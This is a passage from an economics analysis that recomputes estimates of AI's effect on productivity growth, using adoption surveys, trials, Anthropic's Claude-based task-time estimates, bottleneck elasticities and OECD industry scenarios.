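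*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, refines the test by allowing firms to automate part of a task. It covers 420 tasks in 263 occupations. Accuracy becomes steeply more expensive as a system approaches perfection, so it is often cheapest to have AI handle the easy cases and leave the rest to people. When each firm builds its own system, automation is cost-effective for work that accounts for about 11% of the wages spent on vision tasks. That share rises sharply when all firms use one shared service. Using 11% in Acemoglu's formula would reduce his ten-year gain from 0.66% to 0.3%.

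Language models fit the shared case much better, because a firm that buys a chat assistant pays a subscription and the supplier spreads the development cost over millions of users. The 23% therefore seems too low for tasks that a general assistant can do without customization. It is more plausible for tasks that need software built around one firm's records and procedures, although AI also makes such software cheaper to write. Acemoglu's assumption that the vision result carries over to language models is probably the weakest in his calculation, and raising the 23% has a large effect on his estimate.

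Survey estimates of current AI use range from about a fifth of the group surveyed to nearly all of it. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (Agyekum, 2026) cites Statistics Canada's figures for businesses that use AI to produce goods or deliver services: 6.1% in the second quarter of 2024, 12.2% a year later and 19.2% in 2026. Among information and finance companies, the 2026 figure was about four in ten. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Imas), a review of research up to March 2026, describes a survey of nearly 750 executives in which more than half of firms had already invested in AI. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in exposed occupations in Denmark. Among those whose employer supplied a chatbot and training, 93% had used AI at work and 28% used it every day.

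These figures can all be right. A count of businesses gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank, but the formula needs weights based on pay. A firm can invest in AI before its staff use it much, which may be why Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve find that adoption is growing rapidly although most US firms use AI lightly or not at all. The share of people who "have used" AI includes anyone who tried a chatbot once. The formula needs the share of exposed work that people do with AI, which is closer to a share of hours than to a share of people.

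Under the Danish pattern of use, 93 of every 100 workers have used AI and 28 use it daily. If each daily user spends one hour of an eight-hour day working with AI and the other 72 workers don't use it, AI features in 3.5% of all hours. If half of the work in these jobs is exposed, the adoption share is 7%. But if AI doubles the speed of work, one hour with it covers what used to take two, and the share of exposed work done with AI is nearer 14%. The hour a day is only an assumption, but anyone choosing between 93%, 28% and 7% should know which quantity the formula requires.

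An estimate for the next decade also needs the adoption share at the end of the period, not the current one. Simple extrapolation of the Canadian figures implies that most businesses will use AI within a few years. But the share that counts will rise more slowly than the share of businesses, because firms usually add more uses after their first. Agyekum argues that the firms that adopt first probably have the most to gain, so applying their savings to later adopters overstates the total. His tests use synthetic data, so they show that his method could detect such a pattern but not that the pattern exists. The argument is still sound enough to justify a lower average saving whenever an estimator assumes a much higher adoption share.

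### Task savings in trials

To measure what AI saves, researchers give some workers an AI tool at random and compare them with the rest. Acemoglu's 27% comes from early studies of this kind, one on writing and one on call-centre work. Most of the early studies found clear gains:

- Noy and Zhang gave 444 professionals writing tasks such as press releases. Those with ChatGPT finished sooner and produced better work, and the weakest writers gained most.
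- Peng and co-authors found that programmers with a coding assistant needed 56% less time to build a simple web server.
- Dell'Acqua and co-authors tested 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited GPT-4, they worked 25% faster and their results scored 40% higher for quality. On a task chosen to lie beyond its abilities, those with AI did 19 percentage points worse than those without.
- Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an assistant. Agents resolved 14 to 15% more issues per hour, newer agents 30 to 35% more, and the most skilled hardly any more.

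These results are now history. They describe GPT-4 and its predecessors, often on tasks that the researchers chose because AI seemed likely to help.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover more kinds of work, and their results differ more. In three trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, with nearly 5,000 developers in all, Cui and co-authors found that developers who used an AI assistant completed 26% more code changes. In a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 women, AI support reduced radiologists' breast-scan readings by 44% and raised the number of cancers found by 29%. But when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, AI made them 19% slower. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software engineers to learn a new programming library. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference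 too small to distinguish from chance, and scored 50% on a later quiz, against 67% for the others.

The last two results are weak evidence about AI in late 2026, because both samples are small and coding tools have changed greatly since early 2025. The METR trial is more useful as evidence about self-reports. Before starting, the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster, when it had slowed them down. Their impression was wrong by about 40 percentage points. Estimates based on workers' own reports of time saved, or on a model's guess at it, need some check against measured times.

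*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* reports an experiment in which more than 500 professionals worked with one of 13 models or with none. With all the models pooled, AI raised earnings per minute by 81% and quality by 18%. It added $1.58 to total earnings per minute for analysis and writing, but only $0.34 for tasks that required several steps with other software, an effect not statistically distinguishable from zero. Participants could use only a text chat window with few tools, so the trial can't show how much later agents, which operate software themselves, would save.

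In the same experiment, the best models working alone earned grades above 6 out of 7 on the analytical tasks, but people using them averaged about 4.3, the same as people using much weaker models. Users apparently made good drafts worse by editing them towards their own standard. If so, a trial of people assisted by AI will understate what a firm could gain by giving the whole task to AI, and better models will raise measured quality only after people change how they work with them.

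The right exposure figure also depends on what the trial measured. The 56% for the web server is a saving on one task, so it should be multiplied only by the share of pay that goes to similar tasks. The figures for support agents and developers measure output over whole working days, including the hours when AI didn't help, and are equivalent to time savings of about 13% and 21%. Multiplying these savings by the share of exposed tasks in those jobs would discount for the unaffected hours twice. Acemoglu's 27% combines both kinds of study, so it is probably too low for a task on which AI is used and too high for a whole job.

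### Three ways to enter a speed-up

Suppose that a worker with AI does a task *s* times as fast as before. There are three common ways to put this into the formula, and they are almost equal only when *s* is close to 1:

| Speed-up *s* | 1 − 1/*s* | ln *s* | *s* − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.61 | 4.00 |

The first measure, 1 − 1/*s*, is the fraction of the old time that AI saves when it makes a task *s* times as fast. If a report that took five hours now takes one, 80% of the time is free for other work. This is the right measure if people want the same number of reports as before.

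The third, *s* − 1, is the extra output if people still spend five hours but write five reports instead of one. The gain is 400% only if the fifth report is worth as much as the first, which is implausible for most work. A company that needed one market analysis a month won't pay the old price for each of five.

The middle measure is the natural logarithm of *s*, which comes from applying Hulten's theorem in small steps. If AI cuts the time for a task by 1%, then by another 1%, and so on, the theorem applies to each cut, so each adds 1% of the task's share of spending to productivity. About 160 such cuts bring the time down to a fifth of the original. If the task's share of spending stays the same throughout, the total gain is 160 × 1%, or 1.6 times that share. The share stays the same when demand grows just enough to offset the falling cost.

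In the standard model, the measures 1 − 1/*s*, ln *s* and *s* − 1 correspond to elasticities of substitution of 0, 1 and 2. The elasticity measures how easily one task or product replaces another. Without evidence on it, an estimator can use 1 − 1/*s* as the cautious estimate and ln *s* as the middle one. Using *s* − 1 requires a specific reason to expect demand for the work to grow very strongly.

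Reports of trials often leave *s* unclear. "56% faster" implies an *s* of 2.3 if it means the task took 56% less time, as in the web-server study, but only 1.56 if it means a 56% increase in speed. The safe way to get *s* is to divide the average time without AI by the average time with it.

### Savings estimated from conversations with Claude

Anthropic's study of November 2025 covers far more kinds of work than any trial, because Claude estimated the timings. It estimated how long each task would have taken a competent professional without AI and how long the user spent on it with AI. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average and AI saved about 80% of that, which makes *s* equal to 5. The researchers matched the conversations to O*NET tasks, took the logarithm of each speed-up and weighted it by the task's share of working time and the occupation's share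 of total pay. They counted tasks that didn't appear in the conversations as zero. The sum, spread over ten years, gives the 1.8 pp a year added to growth in output per hour.

A gain of 1.8 pp a year adds up to about 18% over a decade. If 1.61 is a typical task saving, the tasks in the conversations must account for roughly 11% of US pay, which is less than Acemoglu's 19.9%. Yet the ten-year gain in TFP comes to about 11%, more than 16 times his 0.66%. The task saving is six times as large as his (1.61 instead of 0.27), and universal adoption multiplies the gain by more than four, while the smaller share of tasks cuts it by nearly half. Using 1 − 1/*s* instead of the logarithm would have reduced the 1.8 pp to about 0.9.

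The researchers checked Claude's time estimates in two ways. First, they reworded the question and compared the answers, which correlated at between 0.89 and 0.93. This shows consistency but not accuracy. Second, they tested Claude on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded both a forecast and the time actually spent. Claude saw only the title and description of each task. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, where 1 means both lists put the tasks in the same order, compared with 0.50 for the developers' forecasts. Giving Claude ten worked examples lowered its rank correlation to 0.39 but raised its score on a second measure, based on the logarithms of the times, from 0.46 to 0.48. The developers scored 0.67 on that second measure.

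A ranking can be perfect even if every estimate is double the true time, so this check is weak evidence of the size of the savings. The researchers found that Claude overestimated the length of short tasks, underestimated long ones and tended to guess too high overall. Suppose the average task really takes 45 minutes without AI, not 90, while the 18 minutes with AI is right. The saving is then 60% and *s* is 2.5, whose logarithm is 0.92. The headline figure falls from 1.8 to about 1.0 pp a year. Nobody has checked the 18 minutes against measured times, and the researchers have no similar data for other occupations. People also tend to bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, but the calculation applies the savings from those conversations to every instance of the tasks in the economy.

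Anthropic's January 2026 report corrected for the fact that AI sometimes fails. Claude judged whether each task had succeeded, and the researchers multiplied each logarithmic gain by the success rate. This lowered the 1.8 pp estimate to 1.2 for conversations in the Claude app and to 1.0 for businesses that connect Claude to their own software. Success was less common on longer tasks, falling in the business data from around 60% for tasks under an hour to about 45% for those that would take a person five hours or more.

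This correction is fairly mild. The researchers justify it by assuming that each task has parts that AI can and can't do, and that workers use AI only for the first kind. If workers instead discover a failure at the end and have to start again, they also lose the time they spent with AI. With *s* equal to 5 and a success rate of two thirds, a task would take 20% of the old time plus the full old time in one case out of three, or 53% on average. The headline figure would then drop to about 0.7 pp a year. Real users probably fall between these two cases, since they often notice a poor answer early. The success rates date from November 2025, and better models will have raised them since.

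The later report does not independently confirm the 1.8 pp estimate. The researchers counted a task only if it appeared in at least 200 of the million conversations, and they chose that minimum because it reproduced their earlier result. If they had counted every task with at least 15 conversations, the estimate would have been about 5 pp a year. The minimum in effect sets the exposure share, and it changes the estimate more than the correction for reliability does. However, 15 conversations out of a million are weak evidence that AI can speed up a task throughout the economy.

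### The scaling-law estimate, recomputed

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* bases its ten-year total of 19.9% on a 175.1% gain, which is *s* − 1 for an *s* of 2.751. It starts from the 81.3% rise in earnings per minute, which makes *s* 1.813. Five years of progress at 8% a year then reduce the remaining time to 0.92⁵, or 66%, and 1.813 ÷ 0.66 is about 2.75. This arithmetic is correct, but the steps are more doubtful.

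Earnings per minute are a poor guide to time saved. Participants earned a fixed $15 for each acceptable task, so a few very fast finishers pull up the average. If one person takes 10 minutes and another takes 40, they earn $1.50 and about 38 cents a minute, which averages to 94 cents. Someone who took their average time of 25 minutes would earn only 60 cents a minute. In the experiment, people without AI took around 25 minutes on average, and all participants together took about 26. Those averages are hard to reconcile with AI having nearly doubled the typical person's speed.

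The 8% a year may also overlap with the 81.3%. To estimate the trend, the study dated each model by the months since ChatGPT's release and assigned zero to people with no AI. Part of the slope could therefore be the difference between having AI and not having it, which the 81.3% already includes. Taken literally, the fitted trend implies that a model released three years after ChatGPT cuts time by about 22%, while an 81.3% rise in speed would cut it by 45%.

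Using year five pushes the estimate the other way. The study treats the midpoint as an average for the decade, but productivity after ten years depends on what AI can do by then. The same trend gives an *s* of 4.17 by year ten. With exposed labour still at 11.3% of GDP, that value raises the gains for the three entries to 8.6%, 16.2% and 36.0%. The 36.0% gain makes sense only if people buy far more of the work.

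Keeping the study's own *s* of 2.751 isolates the effects of the entry and of the missing adoption share:

| Entry | Value | Gain if people use AI on all exposed tasks | Gain with 23% adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 1/*s* | 0.64 | 7.2% | 1.7% |
| ln *s* | 1.01 | 11.5% | 2.6% |
| *s* − 1 | 1.75 | 19.9% | 4.6% |

One experiment thus supports anything from 1.7% to 19.9% over the decade, depending on two choices unrelated to its data. Full adoption is too generous, because some exposed work will still lack suitable software or willing managers after ten years. But 23% is too low for a speed-up of 2.75, because AI that removes nearly two thirds of the time will pay for itself on many tasks where a saving of 27% would not. If 60% is a fair guess for the adoption share, the logarithmic entry gives 6.9% over ten years, or about 0.7 pp a year of TFP growth. That is about ten times Acemoglu's estimate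 and a third of the study's own.

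## Correcting for bottlenecks and for differences between industries

The last estimate, 6.9% over the decade, uses a logarithm that is correct only if demand for a task grows enough to keep its share of spending constant, and demand often grows less than that. If a law firm can draft contracts at a fifth of the old cost but clients want only twice as many, drafting becomes a smaller share of the firm's business, and further savings on it add less to productivity than the formula predicts.

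Hulten's theorem multiplies a gain by the activity's share of GDP before the change, which is safe for small changes but can be far off for large ones. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, illustrate this with the oil crises of the 1970s. Crude oil made up 1.8% of world GDP in 1972, and by 1980 production had fallen about 13% below trend. The theorem gives a loss of world output of 1.8% × 13%, or 0.23%. But buyers could not easily do without oil, so they paid far more for it, and by 1979 its share had risen to 7.6%. Using the average of the two shares, 4.7%, gives a loss of 0.61%, nearly three times as much.

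When AI makes a hard-to-replace task cheaper, that task's share falls, so Hulten's theorem overstates the gain, just as it understated the loss from oil. Baqaee and Farhi show that the simple formula stays accurate for large changes only when shares don't move, which means an elasticity of substitution of 1.

### What a bottleneck does to one job

The usual way to allow for changing shares is a constant-elasticity formula. It gives the cost of one unit of a job's output after AI, with the old cost set to 1:

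unit cost = [Σ w·p^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

Here *w* is a task's share of the job's cost before AI, *p* is the task's new cost as a fraction of the old one, σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and Σ is the sum over all tasks. If working time is the only cost, output per hour is multiplied by 1 ÷ unit cost.

Suppose a consultant spends half the week writing reports and half meeting clients, and AI makes the reports five times as fast to write. Then *w* is 0.5 for each task, and *p* is 0.2 for reports and 1 for meetings. With σ at 0.5, *p* is raised to the power of 0.5, which gives 0.447 for reports and 1 for meetings. The bracket is therefore 0.5 × 0.447 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.724. Squaring that gives a unit cost of 0.524, so output per hour rises 1.91-fold. The formula divides by zero at σ = 1, but as σ approaches 1, the rise in output per hour approaches 5 to the power of 0.5, or about 2.24-fold.

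| Elasticity σ | Output per hour | Share of week then spent on reports | Output per hour if reports took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67-fold | 17% | 2-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.91-fold | 31% | 4-fold |
| 1 | 2.24-fold | 50% | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0, every meeting needs exactly one report, so the consultant uses the freed time to do 1.67 times as many of each. At 0.5, the consultant produces about 3.1 times as many reports and 1.4 times as many meetings, because extra reports can partly make up for a shortage of meetings. At 1, the consultant still spends half the week on reports and writes five times as many.

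The last column shows the ceilings on output, reached when reports take no time. With an elasticity of 0, the consultant would then spend the whole week in meetings and handle twice as many clients, only 20% more than with a five-fold speedup. With an elasticity of 0.5, going from a five-fold speedup to an infinite one more than doubles output, from 1.91 to 4 times its original level. The elasticity therefore matters more for estimates based on very capable AI than for those based on the tools of 2023.

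When a task is only a small part of the total, the formula reduces to a single number that can replace the task saving in the basic calculation:

entry = (1 − *s*^(σ−1)) ÷ (1 − σ)

where *s* is the speed-up. At elasticities of 0 and 2, and in the limit at 1, this gives the three entries in the previous section. For a speed-up of five and an elasticity of 0.5 it gives 1.11, between 0.80 and 1.61. For the scaling-law speed-up of 2.75 it gives 0.79 instead of 1.01, which lowers the ten-year gain from 6.9% to 5.4%, or from about 0.7 to 0.5 pp a year.

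It is easy to check whether the correction is worth making. In a simple economy where workers move freely between activities, Baqaee and Farhi's results imply that

log gain ≈ *w*·ln *s* − ½·*w*(1 − *w*)(1 − σ)(ln *s*)²

The second term is the drag from bottlenecks, which grows with the square of the logarithm of the speed-up. Acemoglu's labour saving of 27% is a speed-up of 1.37. At that speed-up, lowering the elasticity from 1 to 0 reduces his ten-year gain from 0.77% to the 0.66% he reports, or by about 0.01 percentage points a year. Bottlenecks therefore explain almost none of why his estimate is low. At a speed-up of five, the same change in elasticity halves a small task's contribution.

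### Anthropic's bottleneck exercise

Anthropic's researchers made this kind of correction in January 2026. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, give the example of teachers who use AI to prepare lessons faster but spend as long as ever in the classroom. They combined the speed-ups of the tasks within each occupation with a constant-elasticity formula and then added up the occupations as before. The results, in pp a year of growth in output per hour, were:

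| Elasticity within occupations | Before allowing for failures | After allowing for failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.2 (Claude app), 1.0 (business software) |
| 0.5 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.8 (Claude app), 0.6 (business software) |
| 1.5 | 2.2 to 2.6 | – |

The estimate for businesses that connect Claude to their own software is more sensitive to the elasticity of substitution between tasks, because their use is concentrated in fewer tasks and occupations. Concentration tightens the bottleneck when tasks depend on one another, and increases the gain from specialising when one task can substitute for another.

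Applying separate discounts for failures and bottlenecks one after the other makes the estimate too low. For the Claude app, failures alone reduce the estimate by a third and bottlenecks alone reduce it by half. Multiplying the two discounts would leave 0.6 pp, but Appel and colleagues get 0.8 pp. The combined reduction is smaller because, once a bottleneck limits the value of a speed-up, losing part of that speed-up matters less.

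The elasticity of 0.5 in this exercise is stricter than it looks, because the formula that Appel and colleagues use keeps the share of time spent on each task fixed. The consultant would still spend half the week on reports, turn out five times as many, and hold no more meetings than before. With an elasticity of 0.5, that gives a 1.67-fold gain rather than 1.91, the same gain as an elasticity of 0 gives when the consultant can move time from reports to meetings. Baqaee and Farhi's formulas show that, in general, an elasticity of 0.5 with workers unable to move between tasks has the same effect as an elasticity of 0 with workers free to move.

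It seems unlikely that people would keep spending half their week on reports that now take a fifth of the time. If they can shift their hours to other tasks, an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 would lower the 1.8 pp to roughly 1.2 before accounting for failures, based on the ratio of the entries 1.11 and 1.61 for a typical speed-up of five. The published 0.6 to 0.8 pp is better read as the case where tasks within a job must stay in fixed proportions.

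An omission in the other direction is that Appel and colleagues apply bottlenecks only within occupations. They assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between occupations, so in their model a shortage of electricians never holds back the output of programmers. This question concerns industries as much as occupations, and the OECD's economists have studied it more closely.

### The weak-links argument

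The economist Charles Jones and his co-authors have made the most developed case for taking bottlenecks seriously. They start from the idea that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Economists also call this the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 although everything else on board worked. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly, while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

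The history of computing is evidence that bottlenecks matter. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. US growth stayed near 2% a year over that period.

Jones and Tonetti quantify the argument by assuming that AI becomes infinitely productive in part of the economy. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP. If machines could do everything software now does at no cost, GDP would rise by only 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less at the 0.3 they prefer. To approximate automating every cognitive task, they then suppose that AI does half of all work, equivalent to a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. At an elasticity of 0.3, GDP rises by 18%.

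These figures are low partly because the calculation keeps everyone in their current job, so the accountants and programmers whose work AI takes over add nothing to the remaining two thirds of the economy. If they all moved into work that AI can't do, and were as good at it as the people already there, the multiple by which output grows would be 1.5 times as large, for a gain of about 78%. Over a decade, the gain would fall somewhere between, since retraining a tax lawyer as a nurse takes more than a year.

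A gain of 18% is still sizeable by the standards of this literature. Spread over ten years, it would add about 1.7 pp a year to growth, as much as the computer and internet boom did. Jones and Tonetti present it as surprisingly small, which it is compared with an infinite gain. Their argument is strong against forecasts of explosive growth in the near term, but it gives much less support to an estimate below 0.1 pp a year, which depends on low exposure, low adoption and modest savings.

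Jones and Tonetti's evidence for an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks comes mainly from studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. One review of those studies finds an average of 0.3, and recent studies find between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, since firms can also replace labour with capital by switching a task from people to machines. They add that computers' share of US income has fallen from 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000 while computing power grew enormously, as one would expect with an elasticity below 1.

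Both pieces of evidence are about broad averages. They suggest that the economy as a whole has bottlenecks, but they don't show whether drafting and client meetings are easier to substitute for each other than, say, ploughing and harvesting. An elasticity of substitution below 1 is well supported, but choosing between 0.3 and 0.7 is closer to a judgement call, and the choice matters a good deal for large speed-ups.

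Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between the two camps to weak links. Jones and Tonetti's simulations suggest that how quickly machines improve and spread to new tasks matters at least as much. If machines keep improving relative to people at the rate seen across private business since 1950, 3.6 percentage points a year, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would have been with constant growth. At the rate seen in the computer industry, 9.5 points, growth passes 6% a year by 2030. Both simulations use an elasticity of 0.3, so it does not account for the difference.

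### From tasks to industries

Bottlenecks also arise between industries. AI can raise productivity a lot in banking and very little in construction, and people who save money on banking may want more houses, which take as long to build as before. Spending then shifts towards industries whose productivity grows slowly, which reduces overall productivity growth. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD subtract this loss from the gains that industries make and pass on to their customers.

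In finance, information services, publishing and professional services, AI could speed up between 50% and 80% of tasks, depending on whether the estimate includes only the language models of 2023 or also the software built around them. In agriculture, mining and construction, the range is about 10% to 30%. The five most exposed industries make up about a quarter of the economy in the US and 23% in Britain, but only around 15% in Japan, Italy and Germany.

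For adoption, the OECD economists count only firms that use AI regularly in their core business, leaving out those where staff occasionally draft an email with it. They then assume that its use will spread as earlier technologies did, slowly at first, then faster, then levelling off. Their 2025 estimates for the G7 countries combine three adoption paths with two levels of capability:

| Adoption path | Modelled on | Capability | Added growth in output per hour, pp a year |
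|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Electricity | Language models of 2023 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Medium | Computers and the internet | Models with added software | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Fast | Mobile phones | Models with added software | 0.8 to 1.3 |

The ranges within each row reflect differences between countries. In highly exposed countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom, the gains run from 0.4 to 1.3 pp a year across the three scenarios. Elsewhere they are up to 50% smaller, with 0.2 to 0.8 pp in Japan and Italy. By 2034, the share of firms using AI in this way reaches 30% to 60% in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Germany, and 15% to 50% in France, Italy and Japan.

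The slow scenario assumes both slower adoption and less capable AI than the others, so the table can't show how much of the increase from 0.4 to 1.0 comes from each difference. The slow scenario also looks dated, because it holds AI's abilities at the level of early 2023 models for the whole decade, and firms have already built much of the software that it leaves out.

Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, repeat the exercise for 65 US industries and find that AI could add up to 0.9 pp a year to TFP growth. The basic calculation gives about the same result. If AI could help with half of all tasks, 60% of firms used it and it made those tasks 30% more productive, the gain would be 9% over ten years, or about 0.9 pp a year. This estimate and the 1.3 pp above probably describe much the same scenario, since the 1.3 pp is for output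 per hour and includes the effect of extra capital.

The 30% figure is conservative. The *Supplemental Appendix to “Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI”* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief) collects seven studies with an average effect of 37%, or 31% without those on coding. Some of the studies report time saved and others report extra output. Converting them all to extra output raises the average to 57%, or 41% without the coding studies. Using 41% would raise the top estimate by about a third, to around 1.2 percentage points.

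Other models of this type give similar ranges. *GenAI, Growth, and the Multi-Sector Multipliers* (Kuusi, 2025) finds that generative AI adds less than 0.5 pp a year to Finland's growth in the baseline scenarios and more than 1 pp if it automates more work. *AI meets trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues) includes international trade and estimates that AI raises growth in real income per head by between 0.1 and 0.95 pp a year, depending on the country. Real income differs from productivity because it also rises when imported services become cheaper.

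### When the Baumol effect is small

The Baumol effect has been large over long periods. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that US TFP grew by 68% between 1948 and 2014. It would have grown by 87% if every industry had kept its 1948 share of the economy and its productivity had grown as it actually did. Spending moved towards industries with slow productivity growth, which reduced TFP growth by more than a fifth. Part of the shift happened because people buy relatively more of some services as they get richer, whatever the prices.

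This drag could be much weaker for AI's effect over ten years. The 2026 paper finds that the drag is small if buyers can switch fairly easily between the products of different industries, or if workers and capital can move freely between those industries. The appendix explains why with a simple model that is easy to put numbers into.

Suppose the most exposed industries make up a quarter of the economy and nothing else improves. With the OECD's highest inputs (80% of tasks exposed, 60% of firms adopting and a 30% gain), these industries become about 14% more productive over the decade. The last column of the table is for a case in which their productivity doubles instead.

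| Elasticity between industries | Do workers move? | Total gain if exposed industries gain 14% | Total gain if they double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes no difference | 3.3% | 18.9% |
| 0.5 | Yes | 3.2% | 16.4% |
| 0.5 | No | 3.2% | 14.3% |
| 0.2 | Yes | 3.2% | 15.1% |
| 0.2 | No | 2.7% | 6.9% |

If AI's productivity gains are as large as the OECD assumes, the Baumol effect hardly matters unless the elasticity is very low and workers also can't move between industries. If productivity doubles instead, the effect removes almost two thirds of the gain in the worst case. The finding that the drag is small therefore depends on modest gains, and it shouldn't be applied to a forecast in which AI transforms office work within a few years.

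Drawing on several earlier studies, Baqaee and Farhi take 0.9 as a reasonable value for how easily consumers switch between industries. At that value, the drag would be slight even for a doubling. Estimates for firms are lower, at about 0.5 for swapping a firm's own labour and capital for bought-in goods and services, and close to 0 for swapping one bought-in input for another. By contrast, customers can usually switch easily between rival firms in the same industry, so a firm that gets ahead with AI can take its competitors' customers, and the aggregate gain can exceed the simple sum.

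Workers and equipment seem to move slowly between industries. When Baqaee and Farhi simulate industry-level shocks over four years, their model matches the actual movement in industries' shares better if labour can't change industry than if it moves freely. They attribute all of that movement to productivity, which is probably too much, but the result fits common experience. Over ten years labour can shift more, if only through retirement and new entrants.

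The appendix shows that growth is higher when workers can move into industries where productivity rises slowly than when they have to stay in the fast ones. If nobody could leave banking after AI made it twice as productive, banks would have to cut prices until customers wanted all the extra output, and the additional services would be worth little. If some of those people become builders or carers instead, the economy gets more of what it is short of. Filippucci and colleagues therefore recommend retraining and well-functioning capital markets, both of which make it easier to move between industries.

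The aggregate gain also depends on how AI's gains are spread across industries. The OECD economists' 2024 paper includes a scenario in which robots extend AI to manual work. This raises the aggregate gain partly because AI covers more tasks and partly because fewer industries lag behind.

### Reorganising around the bottleneck

The main objection to these corrections is that bottlenecks change as firms adapt. If reports become cheap to produce but meetings still limit a firm's output, the firm may hold fewer and shorter meetings, send clients a draft beforehand, or sell a service that involves no meeting.

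There is good reason to expect this, because a bottleneck takes up a larger share of working time as other tasks get faster, which gives managers more reason to shorten it. At an elasticity of 0, the consultant's meetings go from 50% of the working week to 83%. Shortening every meeting by a fifth would have saved 10% of the time per client before AI, but afterwards it saves 17% and raises output per hour from 1.67 to 2 times its pre-AI level.

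Jones and Tonetti's own historical estimates support the reply. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, while machines and people improved at their actual rates, TFP growth in the US private business sector up to 2023 would have been 87% lower. Weak links would soon have limited the gains from better machines on the old tasks. Growth continued because firms kept finding new tasks to automate.

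Computers' share of income supports the same conclusion. By the constant-elasticity formula, a 100-million-fold fall in the price of computing at an elasticity of 0.3 should have cut computers' share relative to everything else by a factor of about 400,000, if computers had kept doing only the jobs they did in 1970. They still account for 3% of US income. As Jones and Tonetti argue, the fall in the share since 2000 suggests an elasticity below 1, but that the share is still measurable shows how much new work people found for computers.

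*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) offers a theory of how this might happen with AI. In its model, machines become productive at a task by accumulating data on it. When tasks depend on one another, firms direct more capital to the tasks where data are scarce, so the weakest tasks catch up and automation keeps spreading. This spread outweighs the Baumol effect, and capital's share of income rises. The result is theoretical, depends on the model's assumptions, and doesn't show how many years the process would take.

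The reply is weak on timing, which matters for a ten-year estimate. Some bottlenecks can ease quickly, as when a firm changes its meetings next month. Others ease more slowly because they depend on building regulations, medical licensing, the hours a child spends in school, or a patient's need for another person in the room. Baqaee and Farhi note that the speed of adjustment depends on details such as whether workers can move between regions and industries, and nobody has measured that speed for AI.

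For a ten-year estimate, an elasticity of about 0.5 within jobs, with workers free to shift their time, seems a fair central choice. The range runs from 0, if there is little reorganisation, to 1, if there is a lot. If the adoption share or the exposure figure is already based on the assumption that firms will redesign their work around AI, raising the elasticity for the same reason would count that adjustment twice.

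## Converting an estimate into output per hour

At an elasticity of 0.5, the scaling-law speed-up adds 5.4% to TFP over ten years. Output per hour would normally rise by more, because better methods make it worthwhile for firms to install more equipment, which raises output further. Wages and tax revenue depend on output per hour, so forecasting them from a TFP estimate requires converting the estimate first.

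### When capital keeps pace with output

In the growth-accounting identity, growth in output per hour equals TFP growth plus the capital share times growth in capital per hour. Economists usually estimate capital growth by assuming that it matches output growth. If AI raises output by 1% and the number of machines stays the same, the return on each machine rises. Firms then buy more machines until the return falls back to its old level, which in the standard model happens once capital has grown by the same percentage as output.

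Capital per hour and output per hour then grow at the same rate, *g*, so

*g* = TFP growth + capital share × *g*

Moving the last term to the left gives *g* × (1 − capital share) = TFP growth. One minus the capital share is the labour share, and therefore

growth of output per hour = TFP growth ÷ labour share

With a labour share of 0.6, each 1% increase in TFP raises output per hour by 1.67% once capital has grown in step with output. The first 1% of output brings 1% more capital, which adds 0.4% to output. That 0.4% brings more capital, which adds another 0.16%, and these successive gains add up to 1.67%.

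The scaling-law estimate of 5.4% becomes a 9% gain in output per hour, or about 0.9 percentage points a year. Acemoglu's 0.66% becomes 1.1%, the lower end of the GDP range in MIT's article on his work.

The formula also works in reverse, from output per hour to TFP. Anthropic's researchers multiply 1.8 pp a year of added growth in output per hour by the labour share. Their chart shows a result of 1.08 pp, which implies a share of 0.60. In the text, they give 1.1 pp and a share of 0.64, but 0.64 would give 1.15 pp, so 0.60 fits their results better.

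The 1.8 pp estimate is for output per hour because it comes from averaging time savings across the national wage bill. Saving time makes labour more effective, but labour is only about 60% of costs, so the gain in TFP is 60% of the average time saving. Dividing by 0.6 to allow for new capital brings back the original number. When AI saves only labour, the wage-weighted average time saving therefore equals the long-run gain in output per hour. Mistaking the 1.8 pp for a TFP gain and dividing it by 0.6 would give 3.0 pp, which is too high.

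### How far capital follows

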